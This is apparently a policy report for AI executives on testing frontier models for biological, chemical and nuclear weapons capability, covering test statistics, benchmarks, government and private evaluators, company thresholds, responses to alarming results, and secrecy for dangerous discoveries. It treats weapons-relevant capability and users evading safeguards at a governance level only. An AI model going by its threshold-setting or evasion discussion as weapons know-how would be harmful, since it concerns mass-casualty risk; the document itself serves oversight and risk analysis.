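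If a model fails every attempt at a task, the upper limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. It takes about 60 straight failures to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times on each task, in line with earlier work. If a model failed all ten runs on a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

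An executive should decide how many test runs to ask for based on how many times a user could try the task. If someone could try 20 times, and the company wants at most a 5% chance that any of those tries succeeds, the model has to fail about 1,200 times in a row in testing (3 × 20 / 0.05). That many runs is feasible for a question set or a short agent task, but not for red-teaming or a laboratory trial, so a company should never treat a few failures by human testers as proof that the model cannot do a task.

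These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. Real users learn from failures and ask better questions next time, and successes are much harder to recognise in biology than in code. Even after 300 failures at one task, testers know little about how the model would do on a slightly different one, so it is usually better to spread the runs over many versions of the task.

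### Benchmarks that still separate models

A benchmark is a standard test used on many models. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which of them is more capable or how much a new one has improved. It can lose some of its value much earlier, for example when every leading model scores so far above the experts that there is no longer any need to test whether models have reached expert level.

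| Test | What it measures | Recent results | Value in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, two routine tasks | Designing DNA pieces; programming a laboratory robot | Perfect scores for some models | Little for leading models |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%; experts 21.6% | Tracks progress beyond expert level |
| World-Class Biology | Highly specialised knowledge | GPT-6 Astra 59.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra lower | Still separates leading models |
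| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published biological AI tools | GPT-6.2 Astra between 78% and 107%, depending on the task | Still useful, since a model can beat the published tool |
| BioTIER | Refusing dangerous requests and answering safe ones | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts; the best models over 90% | Separates safeguards, not abilities |

Small gains mean little, even on a test where models can still improve. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, or about ten more correct answers. SecureBio concluded that the changes across its tests were mixed and were not a distinct improvement.

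OpenAI has responded to rising scores by using harder tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biology tests for the High level and another for the Critical level, the most serious. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the High tests and made small net progress on the Critical tests.

BioTIER tests a model's safeguards with 542 prompts that specialists wrote and sorted by risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts, so its weakness was answering dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of safe prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. A release-day result is out of date as soon as the company changes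 its safeguards, which it can do at any time, so SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly.

Chemistry has fewer public tests. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the most promising new one, DualChem. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with advice from US government specialists. It tests whether a model recognises when a chemistry question that could come from a researcher is likely to serve a harmful purpose. The test is valuable for judging safeguards, but it does not address the production problems that defeated Aum.

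### What outside testers add

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models with developers. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, which continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

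The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its announcement sets no minimum time for testing before a release. The arrangements are voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

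CAISI is well placed to compare companies' models with each other and with classified intelligence, but it is small. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. An executive can still learn a lot from CAISI's private findings, but the public currently has no way to check whether a company acted on them.

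UK AISI also gets access before release under voluntary agreements. It has more money and a longer record of publishing, but it depends on American companies and the goodwill of the American government. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI said that, by Anthropic's account, only organisations in the United States could use Claude Mythos 5.1.

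The US government then reversed its position, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long the access would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). No published term appears to guarantee UK AISI a minimum number of days of access before a release.

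NNSA contributes classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, which it used to help Anthropic build its classifier. It does not appear to have published how early it sees models or which other companies it helps.

Private evaluators can work quickly and publish what they find. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. It chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model. But private evaluators depend on the companies they assess, which can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out.

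None of these testers can stop a release, but they can influence one. SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. OpenAI also says it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The federal testing framework that the White House finalised in August is also voluntary and covers only hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

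A company can give outside testers more power than the law does. Its contract with an evaluator could guarantee a minimum number of weeks for testing, access to a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to publish findings (apart from dangerous details) and report directly to the board. The company could also promise not to release the model until management has answered the evaluator's findings in writing. These terms would delay the release somewhat, and a rival that skipped them might release first. But customers and officials would have more reason to trust the evaluator's approval, because the evaluator would have been free to withhold it.

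### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of the tests so far check for dangers that someone has already imagined. A model that is good at research might find a new one, and its developer would have no test for it.

The first precaution is to start testing during training. Companies save copies of the model along the way, and cheap tests on each copy can reveal an unexpected jump in capability weeks before the model is finished. The results can also inform decisions about internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a review before internal deployment begins.

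Companies can also forecast a model's capabilities from smaller models. They train several models of increasing size in the same way, measure how scores rise and extend the trend to the full-sized model. This works better for single steps than for whole jobs, because errors build up over a job. Small models that get each step of a ten-step job right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time will complete the job about 0.1%, 0.6% and 3% of the time. It would be hard to predict from those completion rates that a large model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the job 35% of the time. Forecasters should therefore measure the steps. Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, so even these forecasts may be wrong.

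A third approach is to give the model real research tasks and assess the results. OpenAI tried several such tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Turner. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In another, the model had to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI scored the methods' accuracy and novelty separately. The company Sequitur Research also had the model plan and run, without help, several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

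Tests like these come closer to scientific discovery than any question set does, but they are at an early stage. Bio-Probe has only 21 results. If each were a yes-or-no question with even odds, a model would need at least 15 right before luck became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI has not yet decided which results in the simulated laboratory would be worrying. Skill at finding useful enzymes may not carry over to finding weapons, but it would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

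Experts who can recognize when a model does something unexpected in their field may be the best protection against dangers missing from a company's test list. A company could keep a standing panel of working scientists, including specialists in areas it rarely tests, such as sensors and new materials. Each would spend a few days with every major model, working on an unsolved problem from their own research, and then report anything the model could do that they had thought impossible. Most members should return each time, because someone who struggled with the previous version will notice changes that a newcomer would miss, but some should rotate so that the panel does not get used to steady progress.

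Such a panel would have to work securely, since a list of surprising abilities would interest an attacker. Its members should not depend on the company for most of their income. A public body could run one panel for several companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might do this for biology. The Hindustan Times reports that the lab's funding includes £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay the full £200 million, two-thirds of this money will come from firms whose models the scientists would be judging, so the government should choose the panel's members and decide what the panel publishes.

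## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed, and what to do first

In August 2026, Steph Guerra of RAND said that in AI and biology "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). By October, Bill Gates was warning that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, according to the notes in *CB Threat Models*.

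All three could be right, because each had a different threshold in mind. For an executive, the most important threshold is the company's own, since crossing it should make the company act. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Both the "if" and the "then" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

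### What the thresholds cover

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The description of Google's critical level follows the September 2025 wording.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company then does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon | Keeps classifiers, vetted access and security at least as strong as now | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
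| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team's work on a new weapon | Extends those protections to more uses and warns policymakers | The same two people |
| OpenAI High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Strengthens security, and adds safeguards before release | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group |
| OpenAI Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the laboratory work without human help | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
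| Google DeepMind critical level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Adds safeguards and argues in a "safety case" that the remaining risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body |

The last entry relies on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in technology companies' terms.

The thresholds for novices are worded similarly, and none specifies how many novices a model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the policy, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. At 0.01%, ten out of 100,000 people who tried would succeed, but a trial the size of Active Site's, with 77 novices using models, would have less than a 1% chance of recording even one success.

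The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did. No model looks alarming beside its predecessor, but after eight models the attacker's chance has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Google DeepMind is more exposed to this problem, because it considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to test against every year, because people in a control group still remember what they learned from newer tools even when the company doesn't let them use those tools in the test.

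Chemical weapons get little attention at the upper levels. CB-2 covers only weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more, and a chemical agent could hardly do that because it does not reproduce. OpenAI uses its biological tests to judge both biological and chemical risk. A model that could have fixed Aum Shinrikyo's plant might therefore cross neither company's upper threshold. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has critical levels for nuclear and radiological weapons.

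At CB-2, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends. It thinks the industry would probably need security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, which should withstand routine operations by leading state hackers. But for itself, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, lists Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks as "Security Level 2+", which is also lower than the level Anthropic recommends. A company could therefore find that its model can replace a leading weapons scientist, follow its own policy fully, and still store the model where a foreign intelligence service could steal it.

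METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, and some of the policies work quite differently from others. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. A model no more dangerous than one already on the market might never trigger that commitment. In August 2025 xAI set a numerical limit, which is rare. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about biology and chemistry. Because this limit measures refusals, it doesn't show what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

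### How companies have decided so far

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies turned on stronger safeguards because they could not show that their models were below the threshold.

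This is a sensible way to handle doubt when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from a mistake, and both companies could still sell their products. It is much harder to follow when crossing the threshold means halting development, because the company might then have to give up its next model over a doubtful result.

Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the company's critical levels and the lower "tracked" levels it introduced in April. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google could not rule out that the model had crossed various thresholds, and that the report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant. A shorter report would be more useful if it gave the score at which Google would have decided differently.

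Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case so far. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible under the current wording because a model can help significantly without replacing a leading specialist. For example, it might let a team that already has such a specialist finish a year sooner, but not enable a team without one to succeed.

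But that wording was only two weeks old. Until 26 May, the description of CB-2 focused on models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic then changed it to cover only models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, at every stage from designing an agent to releasing it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The June finding would have been much harder to reconcile with the old description.

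That does not prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit the model. The new wording is more precise, and it addresses a real danger that groups without a specialist could attempt something few can attempt now. But a model can also add risk by helping groups that already have a specialist. Suppose five such groups each have a 2% chance a year of producing a new weapon. A model that doubles each group's chance to 4% adds as much risk as one that gives five more groups a 2% chance each, but only the second model would count as crossing CB-2.

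A direct test of CB-2 would give a harmless design problem to two kinds of team, one with the model but no leading specialist and the other with the specialist but no model. Anthropic's later exercise with scientists compared Opus 5.5, released in September, with Mythos 5.2. It estimated how much working time each model saved, but a team can save three weeks and still need the specialist.

Outsiders have little chance to check such a decision. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research. A decision about CB-2 does not require one, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request one. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. At least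 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, so the best-informed objections would probably come from them.

### The first days after a worrying result

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The case concerned cyber security, but it is the best public precedent for acting on alarming but incomplete evidence. OpenAI tightened its controls at once and kept testing. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

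The first job, within hours, is to secure the model's parameters and limit its use inside the company. Executives can cut off all access, restrict it to a short list of users, or leave it unchanged until someone has repeated the test. OpenAI took a middle course with Astra, pausing any work that did not meet stricter security rules and monitoring the rest.

With a biological result, the greater worry is usually that a person will misuse the model, whereas OpenAI restricted network access because its model might break into other systems. The company should therefore let very few people use the version without safeguards, and log everything they ask it. It should also limit who knows the details of the result, because telling all staff exactly which step the model had solved would show a malicious employee where to start.

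OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that could be adapted for this. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Checking a biological result takes days instead of minutes, but the restrictions could likewise stay in place by default unless someone shows they are unnecessary.

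People with no stake in the launch should then repeat the test, because many alarms will be false. A company that runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about an 87% chance of at least one. But if the company repeats only the tests that raise alarms, it will miss real dangers. If a test detects a real danger 70% of the time, requiring two alarms reduces that to 49%. The company should therefore also repeat tests that fall just short of an alarm, and decide beforehand what to do if the two results disagree. An internal team can start immediately, provided its members' bonuses don't depend on the release. An outside evaluator takes longer to arrange but is more credible, so the company should use both when a result could stop a launch.

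The board should hear within days, while it can still influence the decision. Company policies tend to bring directors in late. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the risk report and then tell the board their decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the internal safety group and can decide without it, although a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer system in which a model must pass a safety review before each stage, from research to internal use to release, but it still says only that the safety group and the committee "may" be involved.

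When a result is near a company's highest threshold, directors should insist on approving the release rather than just ask to be kept informed. The safety lead should brief them in person so that they do not depend on management's summary.

The company should tell the government at about the same time. Some laws set reporting deadlines, but officials may need to know sooner so they can compare the result with intelligence. The obvious contact is CAISI, or NNSA for a nuclear result. At first, the company need only report that it has a result and how serious it looks. It can give the details later in a secure room. It should arrange this in advance, because a security clearance can take months. Google already takes part in a voluntary US process that gives officials access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Officials with such access can check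 a worrying result on the model itself.

Executives may hesitate to report a dangerous capability because the government might want it for its own weapons. That concern justifies sharing only the detail officials need and keeping a list of who received it, but not staying silent. US law can treat nuclear weapons information as secret even when a private company produced it, so the employees who made the discovery might no longer be free to discuss it.

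Whether to continue training is usually the most expensive decision. The company can stop, continue with smaller runs, or continue as planned but withhold the release. Over the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

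After a worrying result on a test of a model's biological capabilities, a company should stop training if thieves could steal the model's parameters, or if more training might take the model well beyond what the testers examined. Otherwise, withholding the model from release probably achieves most of the benefit of stopping. If the company stops, it should list the conditions for resuming, because without them the pause is likely to end when people lose patience.

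Someone should also record the decision on the day it is made, including who disagreed and what evidence would have changed the outcome. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. A company could add a similar prediction to its record, such as "no outside tester will get this model to complete the task within six months". Executives would find a specific prediction harder to reinterpret later than a page of general reasons.

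Written commitments also make small failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of some of them (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe.

### Pressure to reach a convenient answer

Once a company has set a launch date, many people there have a reason to hope that a worrying result is wrong. Sales staff have made promises, and engineers want to move on to the next model. Companies can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders rarely hear about the launches that went ahead after a close decision.

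Changing a threshold is less conspicuous than ignoring it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but making it so close to the release made it less convincing.

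A company cannot promise never to change its thresholds, because the early ones are often badly worded. It could promise to apply any change only to models it has not started testing, or to publish a finding under both the old and new wording for any model already in testing. Anthropic had presumably started testing Mythos 5 before it rewrote CB-2, so under either policy readers would have learned whether the model crossed the old threshold.

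OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, has also been a weaker barrier than it sounds. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it does not appear to have published a new version before Astra did. The existing rule required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August some of Astra's training continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but because it writes its own standard, it can also decide when the halt ends. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. Restricted release may well be the right policy for hacking tools, because defenders need them, but a Critical model in biology would have far fewer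 defensive uses to justify it.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model at the same capability level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but they still let the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

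### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pledge

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new policy replaced that promise with regular risk reports and safety goals against which the company publicly grades itself. It also lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take but won't promise to take alone.

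Anthropic reasoned that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company gains very little time if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with no safeguards. The case against the change is that a promise to stop is useful only when a company has a strong reason to continue, and competition is the most likely reason. An exception for competition therefore removes the promise where it would be most useful. Every other company can use the same reasoning, with Anthropic as the rival it must keep up with.

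Anthropic has retained two conditional promises to delay, one if it has a clear lead and the other if all its serious competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control. Both cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed the CB-2 threshold but could not automate AI research would trigger neither. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to do so.

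The competitive argument is also weaker for biology than for AI in general. A company that withholds advanced biology from the public can still sell its model for programming, law and customer service, whereas one that stops training altogether may fall behind in everything. It can also offer biologists a separate version, as OpenAI already does. Anthropic could therefore promise not to offer CB-2 capabilities to the public without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals do. It would lose some scientific customers but would probably remain a leading AI developer.

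### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi was the White House's top biosecurity official in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had already defined an emergency as sustained transmission between people. His team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years and found no unusual rise. Having an agreed definition kept officials from escalating a false alarm, and it would also have kept them from dismissing a real emergency.

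Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and objects that the voluntary White House accord leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes three triggers, each with a matching action:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that previously needed an expert's judgement. Independent evaluators should red-team models before release.
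- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. Biological design tools should have watermarks and other means of tracing their output.
- Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. Screening should expand at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that take orders remotely and on benchtop machines.

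A model that only answers a dangerous question would not set off any of the triggers. That is a good choice, because each trigger concerns the step from information to laboratory work, where the remaining obstacles are. The actions are less convincing, because most would have to be in place before anyone could notice the trigger. Without tracing, for example, a supplier would not know that an AI tool had designed the sequence. The Cambodian case is an exception, since officials would have responded by briefing the president and committing billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments.

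A company could write its own trigger of that kind. It might promise that if a model doubles the share of novices who complete a trial like Active Site's, it will withdraw help with laboratory problems from unvetted users within a week and restore it only with the board's approval. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, the trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Several companies could share the cost, or they could set the trigger on an earlier step, such as growing healthy cells. More novices reach that step, so a smaller trial would be enough.

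## Reviewing discoveries made inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Its scientists can ask the model research questions, and an answer may be dangerous to publish even if nobody outside the company can use the model, because someone who reads the finding in a journal doesn't need an account or a way around the safeguards. Thresholds and release reviews apply to the model itself, so the company needs a separate process for reviewing discoveries made with it.

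This problem has already come up in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. No similar case is publicly known in biology, chemistry or weapons physics.

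### How much a reviewer might have to read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that came mostly from one unreleased model. They show how much material a reviewer could face, though nobody claims they are relevant to weapons. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each manuscript took two working days to read, one specialist would need more than six years to read all 722.

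Many of these discoveries would be hard to judge. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that by the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. There is no equivalent of Lean for a claim about a virus, so a reviewer in biology might have to decide whether a finding is dangerous without knowing whether it is true.

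### What earlier attempts at secrecy achieved

Physicists discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged his colleagues not to publish research on whether a chain reaction was possible, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, and authors voluntarily agreed to hold back those the committee considered sensitive. The *Physical Review* recorded when it had received the papers on plutonium, so their authors could still show in 1946 that they had been first.

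Withholding the results probably helped. One of them showed that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons for use in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same thing, got a figure that was too high, and had no American figure to check it against. The German programme relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because some German researchers suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement but thought purer graphite would cost too much. The silence also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission research had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

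Cryptographers were much less willing to keep quiet. In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, warned a professional society that publishing research on encryption might break export law. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted both after protests. A study group proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the agency could not stop the rest from publishing. The attempt at secrecy largely failed. The public benefited, because the methods that academics published now protect online banking, but only the NSA knows how much foreign intelligence it lost as a result.

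In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the methods. But officials had no practical way to give the full papers to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. After seeing revised versions, the board supported full publication in March 2012, although six of its 18 voting members still opposed it for the Rotterdam paper. Both papers appeared within months. The board had become involved only after the experiments were finished and one team had described its results at a conference. The episode led flu researchers to pause such experiments for about a year.

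In the last case, Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, used public sources and interviews to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. The government sued, and in March 1979 a federal judge barred publication. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The lawsuit delayed the information's release by about six months, but it also drew far more attention to the article and confirmed that at least part of it was right.

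Secrecy worked best in 1940, when few people knew the results, most of them knew one another, and they feared the same enemy. An AI company starts with a similar advantage, because only a handful of employees may have seen a new result. But the company has less time to use that advantage, since other companies have similar models.

### What US law covers

The strictest law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department applied it to private work by classifying parts of the Australian company Silex's laser method for enriching uranium. Anyone who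 discloses restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years.

If a model worked out part of a nuclear bomb design, the company might hold restricted data as soon as the answer reached its server. No law treats biology or chemistry this way. The president's general rules on classification cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot simply classify a private company's discovery about a virus.

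The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field, but only to patent applications. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret and renew the order each year. The inventor can claim compensation for losses caused by the order, but risks up to two years in prison for wilfully disclosing the invention. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. A company that never applies for a patent won't receive a secrecy order, and purely mathematical results can't be patented.

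For most other research, the government's policy favours openness. Under NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985 that is still in force, federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and officials should use classification if they need to control it. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from proprietary research. Research that a company keeps to itself may therefore fall outside the definition. Export rules also generally exempt published research but can apply to technical information that a company keeps private.

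The rules for research on dangerous pathogens depend mainly on who funds it. On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must also check its privately funded work and report any risky projects each year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though not doing so may affect their chances of getting funding later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that a working group would explore rules for privately funded work.

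Research done only on computers is outside the prohibition, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a funded researcher proposes to make the agent. Separate rules cover "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes these rules as covering only possession, use and transfer. A private company could therefore design a more dangerous virus on a computer and publish the design without breaking either set of rules. The policy does list an "information hazard" among the harms that researchers should consider, so publication was evidently considered when it was written. Some states also have rules on companies'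 internal use of models, but these are mainly about assessing catastrophic risks.

### What courts have left open

The *Progressive* case ended before an appeals court could rule, so courts have not settled whether the government can constitutionally stop someone from publishing restricted data they worked out for themselves. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, it held that the government must meet a very heavy burden to block publication in advance.

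No court appears to have ruled on how the Atomic Energy Act applies to a model's output. The penalty for disclosure depends on what a person had reason to believe, which is hard to apply to an answer that no employee had read. A model's parameters might count as a record of restricted data if the model can reproduce a secret. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. A paper that a company chooses to publish would have a stronger claim to protection, because the company is then speaking for itself, even if a model wrote the draft.

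A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If a model made a discovery with no significant human contribution, there might be no valid patent application for a secrecy order to cover.

### A review that a company could run

Screening problems before a model works on them takes less effort than reviewing its findings afterward. A company can check the list of problems it plans to set and remove those whose answers would mainly help an attacker. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Such a broad ban can also hurt defenders, who benefit from finding weaknesses early.

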